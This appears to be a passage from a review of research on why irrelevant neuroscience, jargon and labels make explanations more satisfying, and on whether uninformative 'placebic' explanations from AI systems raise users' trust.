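The researchers also reanalysed the original data and found that the image had a larger effect on students who read criticism of the article (0.56 standard deviations) than on those who didn't (0.31). If the image lends a claim authority that criticism can take away, the effect should have been smaller for students who read the criticism. With 108 students spread over four groups, this difference may have been due to chance, and so may much of the original effect.

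*Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) tested for a wider range of effects in three experiments with 988 people. It compared brain scans with photographs and bar charts, and asked participants whether the research was interesting and worthy of public funding as well as credible. In the first experiment, 180 people rated invented studies on 100-point scales. They rated the research as more interesting with a brain scan (78 points) than with a photograph or a bar chart (70 points), but the scan had no significant effect on their opinion of the reasoning.

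The effect on interest did not reappear in Hook and Farah's two later experiments, with 194 and 614 people, which found no significant effect of the images. These experiments used real news stories about love, bullying and the urge to eat, which they thought would bring out people's fascination with brain scans more strongly. In the larger one, agreement with the articles' conclusions on a 5-point scale averaged 3.72 with a brain scan, 3.74 with a photograph and 3.67 with a bar chart. The 95% interval for the difference between scan and photograph, calculated from the spread of the ratings, runs from about −0.15 to 0.11, which rules out even a modest advantage for the scan.

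Hook and Farah also tested one explanation for the supposed power of brain images, that people who think of the mind as separate from the body may be amazed to see a physical trace of love or temptation. They measured belief in this separation with a questionnaire, and it made no difference to how people responded to the scans.

A brain image may still have an effect when people can compare versions with and without one. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) concluded in *Fooled By the Brain* that images can bias judgments, but perhaps only in certain contexts. In one of their experiments, an image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when people had already seen a version without one. When people saw the image first, it had no effect. This could explain part of the original result, since the students in McCabe and Castel's first two experiments also saw several kinds of illustration.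 It cannot explain the result of the BBC experiment, in which each student read only one article.

The failed replications tested whether a brain image adds anything to articles that already discuss brain research, so they do not count against the effect of neuroscience text. An experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, which Weisberg and colleagues summarise in their 2015 paper, compared explanations without neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, and with irrelevant neuroscience plus a brain image. Irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings, and adding the image did not raise them further. Michael and colleagues found the same difference between text and images across their two sets of replications, which also makes it unlikely that the public had become suspicious of anything to do with the brain.

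### The size of the effect across studies

Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. They included experiments with text, images and mock trials, but excluded experts. On average, neuroscience raised ratings or shifted judgments by 0.25 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.31), measured with Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. With an effect this size, a random person who is given the neuroscience will give a higher rating than a random person who isn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

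The effect varies widely between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that 87% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their prediction interval, the range where the true effect of a similar new study would probably fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.72. The effect in a new experiment could therefore plausibly be anything from a slight drop in ratings to a substantial rise. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the average effect to 0.20 and narrows the prediction interval to between 0.00 and 0.40.

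After removing these outliers, they compared within-subject experiments, in which each person sees material both with and without neuroscience, with between-subject experiments, in which each person sees only one kind.

| Experiments | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| Without eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Within-subject | 0.28 |
| Between-subject | 0.18 |
| Between-subject, measuring satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
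| Between-subject, measuring agreement or how convincing the material was | 0.09 |

Text also had a stronger average effect than brain images, which fits the failed replications. Combining text with images did not reliably increase the effect.

The gap between satisfaction and agreement matters most for judging whether irrelevant detail persuades people or only pleases them. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed the gap after looking at the data, so it needs more support than a difference they had predicted. The comparison is also uneven, because 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement are the BBC experiment and its ten replications. All 11 used pictures, so the weak effect could come from the pictures rather than the question people answered.

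One experiment with text avoids this problem because the same participants answered several kinds of question. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah gave people a description of a flawed study, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. According to Bennett and McLaughlin, the neuroscience did not make the study more convincing or help people find the flaw. But people who read it rated the study's quality somewhat higher and their own understanding much higher, by 0.94 standard deviations. This suggests that the difference between satisfaction and agreement is real.

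Publication bias could have inflated all these averages. If journals prefer positive results, small studies with weak effects will tend to stay unpublished, and the published small studies will have suspiciously large effects. Bennett and McLaughlin found this pattern. They also located four unpublished studies, only one of which had a significant result. They calculate that it would take 5,270 studies with null results to make the average effect nonsignificant, but that only addresses whether there is any effect at all. The more realistic worry is that the true average is, say, 0.15 instead of 0.25.

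Small studies might also show large effects because of what they measured, and not because studies with disappointing results are missing. Most of the smallest studies measured satisfaction or quality, where the effect seems to be larger anyway. The two explanations are hard to separate with the available data.

Bennett and McLaughlin averaged over good and circular explanations in each experiment, so their analysis provides little evidence about the interaction that made the 2008 paper interesting. Among novices, neuroscience raised ratings by 0.89 points for circular explanations and 0.04 for good ones, which average to about 0.47. If the original pattern is right, this pooled figure probably understates the effect of neuroscience on circular explanations and overstates its effect on good ones.

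As the public has become used to neuroscience, the average effect has fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, a decline too small to distinguish from zero.

The courtroom experiments are the hardest to interpret. Brain images usually make no difference to whether mock jurors convict, but in several experiments, jurors who saw neuroscientific evidence were less likely to choose the death penalty over life imprisonment. Bennett and McLaughlin think that a brain abnormality may make a violent defendant seem both less to blame and more dangerous. These effects may cancel out when jurors choose between conviction and acquittal. When the alternative to execution is life in prison, jurors can be lenient without letting the defendant go. In either case, they may be treating the abnormality as evidence about responsibility, so it would be a mistake to count a lighter sentence as a seductive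 allure effect, in which people find an explanation more satisfying because it includes a sentence about the frontal lobe that explains nothing.

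## Why irrelevant detail makes explanations more satisfying

Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raises its ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. Psychologists have proposed at least six accounts of why this happens, and each makes a testable prediction. For example, if readers like length, any padding should raise ratings, and if science impresses them, a chemical formula should work as well as a brain region.

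| Account | Why irrelevant detail would help | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | People take a longer explanation for a more thorough one | Neuroscience still helps when both versions are equally long |
| Ease of reading | Material that is easy to take in feels more convincing | Detail makes an explanation harder to follow but more satisfying |
| Authority of science | Technical terms, formulas and charts suggest that experts stand behind the claim | Detail from one prestigious science helps much less than detail from another |
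| More basic science | People prefer explanations in terms of a more fundamental science, such as chemistry for biology | Such detail does not help outside psychology |
| Label taken for a cause | A name suggests that something real lies behind the behavior | A name helps just as much when the text already states a cause |
| Assumption of relevance | Readers expect a speaker to include only what bears on the question, so they supply a connection | Detail helps just as much when readers know that someone added it at random |

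More than one account could be correct, because a sentence about the frontal lobe makes an explanation longer, more technical and more scientific-sounding at once. The most informative experiments change one of these properties and hold the others constant.

### Length

In their 2015 experiment, Weisberg and colleagues wrote long and short versions of each explanation to separate the effect of length from the effect of neuroscience. They lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding superfluous psychology, and shortened the explanations with neuroscience to match the original length of those without it. Each participant saw only one combination of length and neuroscience.

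Long explanations averaged 0.34 on the scale from −3 to +3, and short ones 0.12. The effect of neuroscience was almost the same size and independent of length, so length does not account for it. But an experiment that adds neuroscience without controlling for length could find an effect about twice as large as that of neuroscience alone. The preference for length came entirely from women, who rated long explanations 0.41 points above short ones, while men rated them 0.06 points below. The researchers had not expected this difference and could not explain it, so the length effect may not carry over to other groups.

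*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of irrelevant neuroscience and irrelevant social science. In one experiment, 90 students rated 18 explanations on a 7-point scale. Some explanations ended with an irrelevant sentence of neuroscience, some with an irrelevant sentence of social science, and some had nothing added. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by 0.48 points. Adding social science raised them by 0.18, which was not significant (95% interval about −0.05 to 0.41, calculated from the test statistic). Explanations with neuroscience were rated 0.31 points higher than those with social science.

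This again suggests that length explains at most part of the effect, but the two kinds of sentence differed in more than their subject. In an explanation of how people rotate objects in their minds, the neuroscience sentence described which brain areas were active in the participants. The social science sentence was about how perception of complex objects depends on how industrialised a society is. Only the first was about the experiment, so readers may have preferred it because it seemed more relevant.

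### Ease of reading

In an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues with 91 students, neuroscience text raised ratings by 0.88 points, and adding brain images raised them by only another 0.05. A larger effect from the images would have been plausible, because people tend to trust material they can process easily, and a brain picture might make an argument feel easier to grasp.

Technical language provides a stronger test of whether ease of reading makes explanations satisfying, because it makes text harder to read. In nine experiments with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo wrote circular explanations of unfamiliar facts, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. One version said only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Others mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. When jargon replaced plain words without changing the text's length, people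 found the explanations 0.48 points less comprehensible on a 7-point scale but 0.40 points more satisfying, the opposite of what ease of reading would predict.

Difficulty could still help by hiding that an explanation is circular. In the 2008 materials, the neuroscience came between the finding and its restatement. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues instead put the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end and still found a large effect, about as strong for good explanations as for circular ones. Neuroscience must therefore do more than hide circularity. Their result also makes it less likely that the separate sentence is why the effect was weaker in Väth and colleagues' materials.

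### The authority of science

Irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying than irrelevant detail from other respected sciences does, so the prestige of science probably doesn't explain its whole effect. In an experiment with 96 students, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replaced the explanations that had no addition with ones that ended in irrelevant genetics, biochemistry, physics, mathematics or computer science. Explanations with these "hard science" endings scored 0.20 points higher than those with social science, but those with neuroscience scored 0.33 points higher than those with hard science. Neuroscience was also more appealing than the hard sciences in a fourth experiment.

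Students rated neuroscience above every other field for its rigor, its prestige and the gap between experts and laypeople. They put it only slightly ahead of the other natural sciences, which they admired much more than the social sciences. But switching from hard science to neuroscience improved the ratings of explanations more than switching from social science to hard science did. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest instead that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, and so as the best explanation for behavior, though they did not measure this belief directly. Students' beliefs about free will, or about whether the mind is separate from the brain, did not predict how much neuroscience swayed them.

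Irrelevant neuroscience seems to make explanations more satisfying even when it contains no technical terms. Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that mentioned "brain scans" and a "visual area" with ones that specified fMRI and the parietal lobe. Both kinds received an average rating of about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. The −0.03 came from participants in an earlier experiment, so the comparison with no neuroscience is less reliable than the comparison between the two kinds.

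Some readers treat mentions of the brain as a sign of a good explanation. When Weisberg and colleagues asked people to justify their choice between two explanations, 58% of the justifications in the groups that saw neuroscience included a word such as "brain" or "lobe", and 84% of those presented it as a strength. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff", though another dismissed such material as mumbo jumbo.

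#### Formulas and charts

The best-known evidence involving mathematics is Kimmo Eriksson's 2012 experiment, *The nonsense math effect*. Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. One of the abstracts, which varied from person to person, had an extra sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. People tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract contained the equation, although the equation made no sense there. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show the effect.

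This result fits the authority account, and it resembles the pattern for neuroscience, where people who know the subject are less swayed by irrelevant detail. It also fits the assumption of relevance, because a reader who cannot follow an equation has little choice but to trust that it belongs in the abstract. The experiment used only two abstracts and one nonsensical sentence, so it is weak evidence about formulas in general.

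The evidence on charts is weaker. In *Blinded with science* (2016), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink told people about a drug that had reduced the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. About 97% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. Each group had about 30 people, so the gap is eight or nine people. In another experiment, people who saw the drug's chemical formula expected it to work for longer.

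Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the chart experiment four times with a total of 623 people. They suspected that the chart was not trivial, since it could help readers see how large the reduction was. The chart seemed to improve understanding a little, but text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less so. The original result is also in doubt because Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The claim that a trivial chart makes people believe a drug works has little support.

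#### Prior belief

In two experiments, people rated neuroscience more highly when it supported their existing views, whereas authority should also influence people who dislike the conclusion. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) gave 150 Americans a newspaper article about an invented brain-scan study of violent offenders who had watched either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement. In one version, a researcher concluded from the scans that the death penalty deters crime, and in the other that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty rated the neuroscience more highly when it found a deterrent effect, and opponents rated it more highly when it did not. The second experiment, with 149 people and an article about whether fetuses feel pain, found the same pattern more strongly.

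Brain scans are therefore not persuasive enough to override what people already think about a controversial issue. These experiments cannot show whether neuroscience has any allure, because every article included neuroscience. The scans were also relevant, since they were the main evidence for each conclusion. Readers have much less reason to take sides on most of the findings in the seductive allure experiments, such as babies' arithmetic.

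### A preference for more basic science

Many scientists explain events by describing smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Psychologists call this a reductive explanation. People who have learned that such explanations are often good might come to like anything that looks like one.

*Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) tested this with six fields, ordered from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. It used explanations of 24 phenomena, four from each field. Half of the 259 participants read explanations that stayed within the field, and the others read explanations with irrelevant detail from the next field down. For physics, the detail referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The explanations of each phenomenon differed in length by no more than four words.

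Explanations with irrelevant detail from a more basic science averaged 1.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The gap between good and bad explanations was much larger, 1.76 to 0.53. When Hopkins and colleagues analysed each field separately, the effect was significant only in psychology, though it went in the same direction in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, however, people liked explanations less when they contained irrelevant psychology. A general preference for more basic science would have raised ratings there too, so the researchers had to add a second explanation, that people think poorly of psychology.

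One of their examples also shows how hard it is to write truly irrelevant detail. Male anole lizards bob their heads at other males as a sign of aggression, because they see them as a threat. The bad explanation is that the males are looking for mates. To make it reductive, the researchers added that "aggressive behavior is known to be associated with elevated levels of testosterone". This mentions aggression, the correct answer, which the bad explanation had left out. Readers who preferred the longer version may have been responding to that hint rather than to the extra biology. Experts had confirmed that the added text explained nothing further, but they may have been comparing it with the good explanation, which already mentions aggression.

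People seem to have a sense of which science bears on which question. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which methods would help scientists investigate a range of phenomena. Participants mostly chose methods from the same field as the phenomenon or from the next more fundamental one, so they did not think that everything should be explained in terms of atoms. Pairing psychology with neuroscience was especially popular.

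Choosing a useful method is different from being satisfied by an irrelevant sentence. The evidence that irrelevant sentences make explanations more satisfying has weakened since Wilson and colleagues failed to replicate the effect, which they suggest may be changing over time. In a 2023 conference abstract, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues also report that it made no difference whether the topic was politicised or whether participants were liberal or conservative. People may have a general preference for more basic science, but it is probably too small or too unreliable to explain the effect of neuroscience.

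### Names mistaken for causes

In Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The examiners applaud, although he has only given the effect a name.

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, found that people were more satisfied with an explanation of someone's behavior when it included a name the researchers had invented. In their first experiment, 160 people read about someone who behaved oddly, such as Randy, who took a painting from his office after a colleague jokingly told him to. Half learned that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The rest learned that he had "Depathapy", defined as that same tendency. Another team later replicated the effect.

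Giffin and colleagues think a name helps because it leads people to infer an underlying cause, though it could also suggest that the behavior is stable, that it has a biological basis, or that doctors recognise the condition. To test their explanation, they told everyone that Randy's condition caused the behavior, but named the condition in only one version of the text. If a name helps by implying a cause, it should help less when the text already states one. They report that the results supported this account.

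How widely a name is used may matter as well. In experiments with 1,054 people, some of them mental health professionals, Hemmatian (2020) found that circular diagnostic labels seemed more explanatory when they were in common use. Common use also made people more likely to believe that the symptoms shared a cause. Outside a laboratory this is often a sensible inference, because doctors tend to have some reason for grouping symptoms under one name. People make the same inference from a made-up name, where it is unfounded. The label account can explain why people accept "Depathapy" or an unfamiliar chemical term, but it is less able to explain the effect of a plain reference to brain scans, which does not name a new condition or process.

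### The assumption that a speaker stays on the subject

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners assume speakers are trying to be relevant, and work out unstated meanings on that basis. If someone asks where to buy petrol and hears that there is a garage around the corner, they conclude that the garage is open. Readers may likewise assume that a sentence about the frontal lobe is relevant and infer an unstated meaning from it. The researchers know the sentence is irrelevant, but the participants have no reason to expect an explanation to include irrelevant information.

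Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, applied this idea to circular explanations. In one of their examples, vocal cords raise or lower a voice by "modulating the frequency of vibrations" in the air. This restates the change of pitch in terms of physics without explaining how vocal cords cause it. But it does suggest that the answer involves vibrations, so readers learn where to look, and on this view their satisfaction is partly justified.

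In one study, 260 people rated how much insight one-sentence explanations gave them on a 100-point scale. Circular explanations in terms of physics scored about 12 points higher than circular explanations in everyday language. Real explanations, such as that throat muscles stretch or shorten the vocal cords, scored about 20 points higher. In a second study with 89 people, those who found a circular explanation insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (r = 0.50) and would help them search for more information (r = 0.42).

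These correlations are compatible with the account, but people who like an explanation may simply rate it highly on every question. Meyer and Keil had a better test, which was whether prior knowledge changed the ratings. If only new facts mattered, people who already knew that vocal cords alter the frequency of vibrations should find the sentence empty. Prior knowledge made no significant difference. However, only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who said they had already made the connection, and they said so after reading the explanation. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, were about 0.8. A value of 1 favors neither hypothesis, so the study provides almost no evidence that prior knowledge is unimportant.

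Cruz and Lombrozo's jargon experiments provide more support for a closely related idea, that readers notice a gap in an explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. If so, jargon should make circular explanations more satisfying but not complete ones, which have no gap. In an experiment with 1,014 people, adding jargon made circular explanations 0.80 points more satisfying and changed ratings of complete ones by only −0.04. Readers also said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Jargon made the writer seem more expert in both cases, so if apparent expertise were enough to make an explanation satisfying, the complete ones should have become more satisfying too.

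Readers could be right to assume this. One circular explanation said that food waste produces greenhouse gases through chemical transformations, "specifically, hydrolysis and acidogenesis". These are real steps in the process. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore replaced some terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis". People still found the explanations more satisfying and less incomplete, though they could not have known anything about the words.

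The researchers then tried to make people notice the gap in the circular explanations. After people attempted a follow-up question that they could answer only with a complete explanation, the advantage of jargon in circular explanations shrank by 0.41 points. Asking people to write their own explanation had a similar effect, lowering satisfaction with the jargon versions by 0.42 points and slightly raising it for the plain ones. These results are better evidence than the researchers' statistical finding that perceived gaps account for the effect, because "satisfying" and "without gaps" are nearly the same judgment.

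In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) also found that how much people thought they had learned fully accounted for their preference for uninformative reductive explanations. Across the same studies, satisfaction was only weakly related to how much people had actually learned, as measured by multiple-choice or recall tests. Readers seem to be satisfied because they believe the extra sentence taught them something about the question.

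### The elaboration likelihood model

Some of these accounts fit into the elaboration likelihood model, a broader theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this take what the model calls the central route, judging the message mainly on the strength of its arguments. Those who lack the motivation or the knowledge take the peripheral route, relying on surface cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

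In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman gave students arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation. Students who were told the exam would affect them were influenced most by the quality of the arguments. Those who were told it would begin in ten years were influenced more by whether the proposal came from an expert source or a high school class. In a later experiment, Petty and Cacioppo found that nine arguments persuaded uninvolved students more than three did, even when the arguments were weak.

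The model predicts the preference for longer explanations, and that experts will resist irrelevant detail from their own field because they know enough to assess it. It also fits the finding that jargon is less appealing when people have to answer a question about the explanation. The mindlessness account of the copying machine experiment makes a similar prediction about effort, but it concerns whether people grant a request.

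If the model is right, careful thinkers should be less susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience, but Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found almost no sign of this using three tests of reflection and logic. In their second experiment, students who did well on these tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, so they had evidently examined the arguments. Yet only one of six correlations between test scores and the effect of neuroscience was significant, and it was weak (r = −0.24). None was significant in their third experiment. One could reasonably reply that logic does not help someone who knows nothing about the frontal lobe, but this would attribute the effect to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of thought.

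Petty and Cacioppo also designed the model to explain changes of opinion. If irrelevant neuroscience worked as a persuasive cue, it should affect agreement at least as much as satisfaction, but Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis suggests that it affects satisfaction more. The model also doesn't specify which features will act as cues, so it doesn't predict that a sentence about the brain will work better than one about genes, or that adding a brain image to the sentence will have no further effect. None of these neuroscience experiments tested the model directly by varying how much the answer mattered to readers, as Petty and Cacioppo did with the exam.

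### Which accounts fit the evidence best

The idea that readers assume the details they are given are relevant currently explains the most findings. It explains why invented jargon works, why hard science sentences that have little to do with the people in the study have a smaller effect, and why experts, who can tell that a connection is missing, resist the effect. It may also explain why neuroscience works so well in explanations of psychology. Most people know that thinking happens in the brain, so they can easily imagine how a brain region might be part of the answer. Length separately adds to satisfaction, and a name can add to it by implying a cause. Authority probably helps a little, but it does not explain why jargon fails to improve complete explanations. Ease of reading cannot explain the effect of jargon, because jargon makes explanations harder to understand.

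If readers use the extra sentence to fill a gap, it should help good explanations less than circular ones. The main difficulty is that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same benefit for both. Their good explanations were short and may have had gaps too, but Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon did not help explanations with a partial mechanism. The decisive experiment would be to tell readers that a computer had picked the extra sentence at random. Meyer and Keil predict that a circular explanation will seem less insightful if readers know someone chose its level of description at random, but they have not tested this.

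## Trust ratings of AI systems that give uninformative explanations

The neuroscience experiments asked people to judge an explanation, but researchers who study AI systems more often want to know how much people trust the system that gave it. Someone can like an explanation of an algorithm and still doubt the algorithm's advice. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first experiment on whether empty explanations raise trust in an AI system as much as real ones do.

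### The diet app

The researchers invited 30 people with IT backgrounds to their laboratory and randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of a nutrition app. Participants planned meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. One version of the app gave no explanations. The other two explained at several points why the app requested the mother's details and why it recommended a meal.

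| Subject | Placebic version | Real version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details in general | "because they are necessary for the algorithm" | The algorithm works out calorie and nutrient needs and builds a plan from them |
| Age, weight and height | "because the algorithm takes them into account" | The algorithm uses them to calculate figures such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake |
| Diet goal | "so that the algorithm can adjust your plan accordingly" | So that the algorithm can take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values |
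| Recommended meal | It will give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm" | It will give the best result since its calories and nutritional values fit the personal details |

The real version also showed how certain the system was about a recommendation. The two texts about the diet goal are almost the same, so the content hardly varied on that screen. The researchers had also scripted the recommendations in advance, so the "real" explanations, though informative to anyone who believed them, described an algorithm that did not exist.

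Afterwards, participants rated statements about the app from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper gives medians and the number of people who chose each answer. The means below are calculated from those counts.

| Statement | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| The information is believable | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
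| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of the five | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Averaged over the five statements, the presence effect is 0.66 points and the content effect is 0.22, so placebic explanations produced about three quarters of the gain that real ones did. Eight of the ten people who read placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six who read real explanations and two who read none. Eight of the placebic group also said that the app's explanations had made the algorithm more understandable, although those explanations contained no information about how it worked.

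Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, but their data still provide some evidence about the presence effect. The largest gap was on the statement about trusting the algorithm, where the placebic group scored 1.3 points higher than the group without explanations (95% interval about 0.65 to 1.95). Ten people per group are enough to detect an effect of that size. The content effect on the same statement was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.94, so real explanations might have added nothing to trust beyond what placebic ones did, or almost a full point on a 5-point scale. The placebic and real-explanation groups would fail an equivalence test with a margin of half a point. Eiband and colleagues write only that placebic explanations "may" produce similar levels of trust.

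### The disliked salad

Participants also chose between a salad, which the app recommended for lunch, and two alternatives. The mother liked salad least of all foods and wanted to eat something else if that did not affect the result too much. None of the ten participants without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten given placebic explanations and four of the ten given real ones.

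Chance could fairly easily have produced the gap between 0 of 10 and 4 of 10 (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p of about .09). Combining the two groups that read explanations gives 8 of 20 against 0 of 10 (p = .03), but this comparison mixes the effect of having an explanation with the effect of its content. The identical results for placebic and real explanations are weak evidence that the two have the same effect, because the 95% interval for the difference extends about 37 percentage points in either direction.

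People who made the same choice also gave different reasons for it. The four who chose the salad after reading real explanations cited the system's high certainty. Five others in their group had noticed the same figure but thought the salad's advantage over the alternatives was too small to outweigh the mother's taste. In the placebic group, the four who chose the salad wanted the best possible result for her. Three others knew that the algorithm predicted a better result with the salad but put her preferences first. The remaining three considered the information insufficient, so at least these three seem to have looked for a reason and noticed that they had not received one. None of these responses resembles the mindless compliance that Langer and colleagues proposed for small requests at the copying machine.

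The placebic text about the meal also had some content, because it assured readers that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal. People without explanations could see that the app recommended the salad, but they did not get this assurance, which mattered to the decision because the mother would give up her preference only for the sake of the result. The words "since it was calculated by the algorithm" added a claim of authority. A person who chose the salad may have been responding to the promise, to the authority of a calculation, or merely to text phrased as a reason. The promise could also have raised trust ratings, since participants filled in the questionnaire after reading it.

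A fourth version of the app could distinguish between these possibilities by promising the best result without a reason. If people chose the salad just as often, the empty reason would have made no difference.

### The placebic baseline

The diet-app paper's most lasting contribution is its proposal to use placebic explanations as a baseline. Eiband and colleagues also suggest that products could show them to new users until the system has collected enough information to give real ones. But they worry that companies could use placebic explanations to deceive people, much as "dark patterns" in interface design trick users into choices they would not otherwise make.

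Few researchers have used placebic explanations, which contain no useful information, as a baseline. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, uses the older design, which lacks this baseline. Participants made loan decisions with AI systems and then rated their trust in them. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with contextual ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. The largest increase, 0.53 of the total 1.24 points, came from adding basic explanations, and novices responded most to the presence of an explanation. Without a placebic group, nobody can tell how much of that 0.53-point increase came from the content of the explanations.

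Placebic explanations are a neutral baseline only if their wording is neutral. The promise about the salad shows how easily a text meant to be uninformative can include a persuasive claim. Shymanski and colleagues add that different kinds of placebic explanation may have different effects. Theirs mostly restated what people already knew, but researchers could also use tautologies or off-topic remarks. Unlike drug trials, which can all use the same sugar pill, experiments on explanations each need new placebic texts, and a poorly chosen text could make real explanations look better or worse than they are.

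Later experiments have used larger groups but have mostly not measured trust. The chess and Social Security studies mainly measured satisfaction and performance, and Pias and colleagues (2024) found that a placebic explanation increased agreement with an AI classifier. Wiski's students did rate their trust, and the placebic sentence did not significantly increase it, but with 12 students per group this is very weak evidence against the diet-app result.

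### Human rules and learned rules

A stranger who politely asks to go first at a copying machine may succeed with an empty reason because the listener responds to the courtesy. If so, an empty reason should be less effective coming from a machine, since people have little cause to be polite to software. Shymanski and colleagues cite two experiments that seem to confirm this. They summarise both as showing that placebic (empty) explanations helped when the source was human but not when it was a machine.

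The larger of the two studies, Liu's *In AI We Trust?* (2021), had 491 participants, who used a website that either detected fake news or assessed personality. Some received no explanation of its decisions, some a placebic (uninformative) one and some a real one. Liu also told one group that people had written the system's rules, and the other that the system had learned them from data.

Both groups therefore believed they were dealing with an AI system. The source that Shymanski and colleagues describe as human was a program following human-made rules. The finding is narrower as a result, because the study did not compare a human decision-maker with a machine. Perhaps an empty reason reassures people when they can imagine a person who knows the real one, and there may be no such person when an algorithm has found its own patterns in the data.

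Liu explains the difference between the systems partly through social presence, the feeling of being in contact with another person. The system with learned rules produced less of it, which made people more uncertain and less trusting. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust overall, though by different mechanisms for the two kinds of system. The experiment partly confirms the diet-app result with sixteen times as many people, but the result may depend on what users believe about the system.

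The second experiment, reported by Lee and colleagues in 2022, did compare people with machines. Its 384 participants saw a news website where either a human or an AI moderator had removed readers' comments. The site gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one, and the remaining comments either agreed or disagreed with the participant's opinion. The researchers asked how strongly participants suspected political motives behind the removals.

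Without an explanation, people were more suspicious of the AI moderator than of the human one. A real explanation reduced suspicion compared with none, but only for the AI moderator. Shymanski and colleagues found that placebic explanations, which give an empty reason, made human moderators seem less biased but had no effect for AI moderators. Only explanations with real content therefore improved ratings of the AI moderator. The results for the human moderator are odd because an empty reason helped when a real one did not. A specific reason may give readers something to disagree with, but an isolated result like this may also be due to chance.

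Neither experiment could easily provide enough evidence of a difference between human and machine sources. If an empty reason has a significant effect for one source and a nonsignificant effect for the other, the two effects may still be the same size. Researchers have to test the difference between them, which is hard to estimate. Assuming equal group sizes, Liu had about 82 people for each combination of rules and explanation. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 standard deviations either side of the observed difference between two effects of giving an explanation. For Lee and colleagues, with about 64 people per combination, the figure is 0.49. Experiments of this size could miss even a moderate difference between humans and machines, or show one by chance.

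The diet app results also fit poorly with the idea that uninformative explanations fail to raise trust when they come from machines. Every placebic explanation in the app mentioned "the algorithm", yet trust still rose. Users may have assumed the algorithm followed rules made by people, since dietitians use standard formulas to calculate calorie needs. They also worked in or had studied IT, so they may have trusted a calculation more than most people would.

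People also have mixed attitudes to machines. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults warnings on social media posts from either a human or an AI fact-checker. The warnings cited evidence, cited suspicious wording, or gave no grounds. Trust depended on how strongly the interface brought to mind the belief that machines are objective and accurate. Participants also distrusted AI for its lack of human judgment, and Liao says in a Penn State article that the two views offset each other. An experiment that evokes one view more than the other could therefore find more or less trust in machines, even if the explanations were the same. The study had no placebic condition, so it cannot show whether an empty reason shifts this balance.

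### A robot that gives an empty reason

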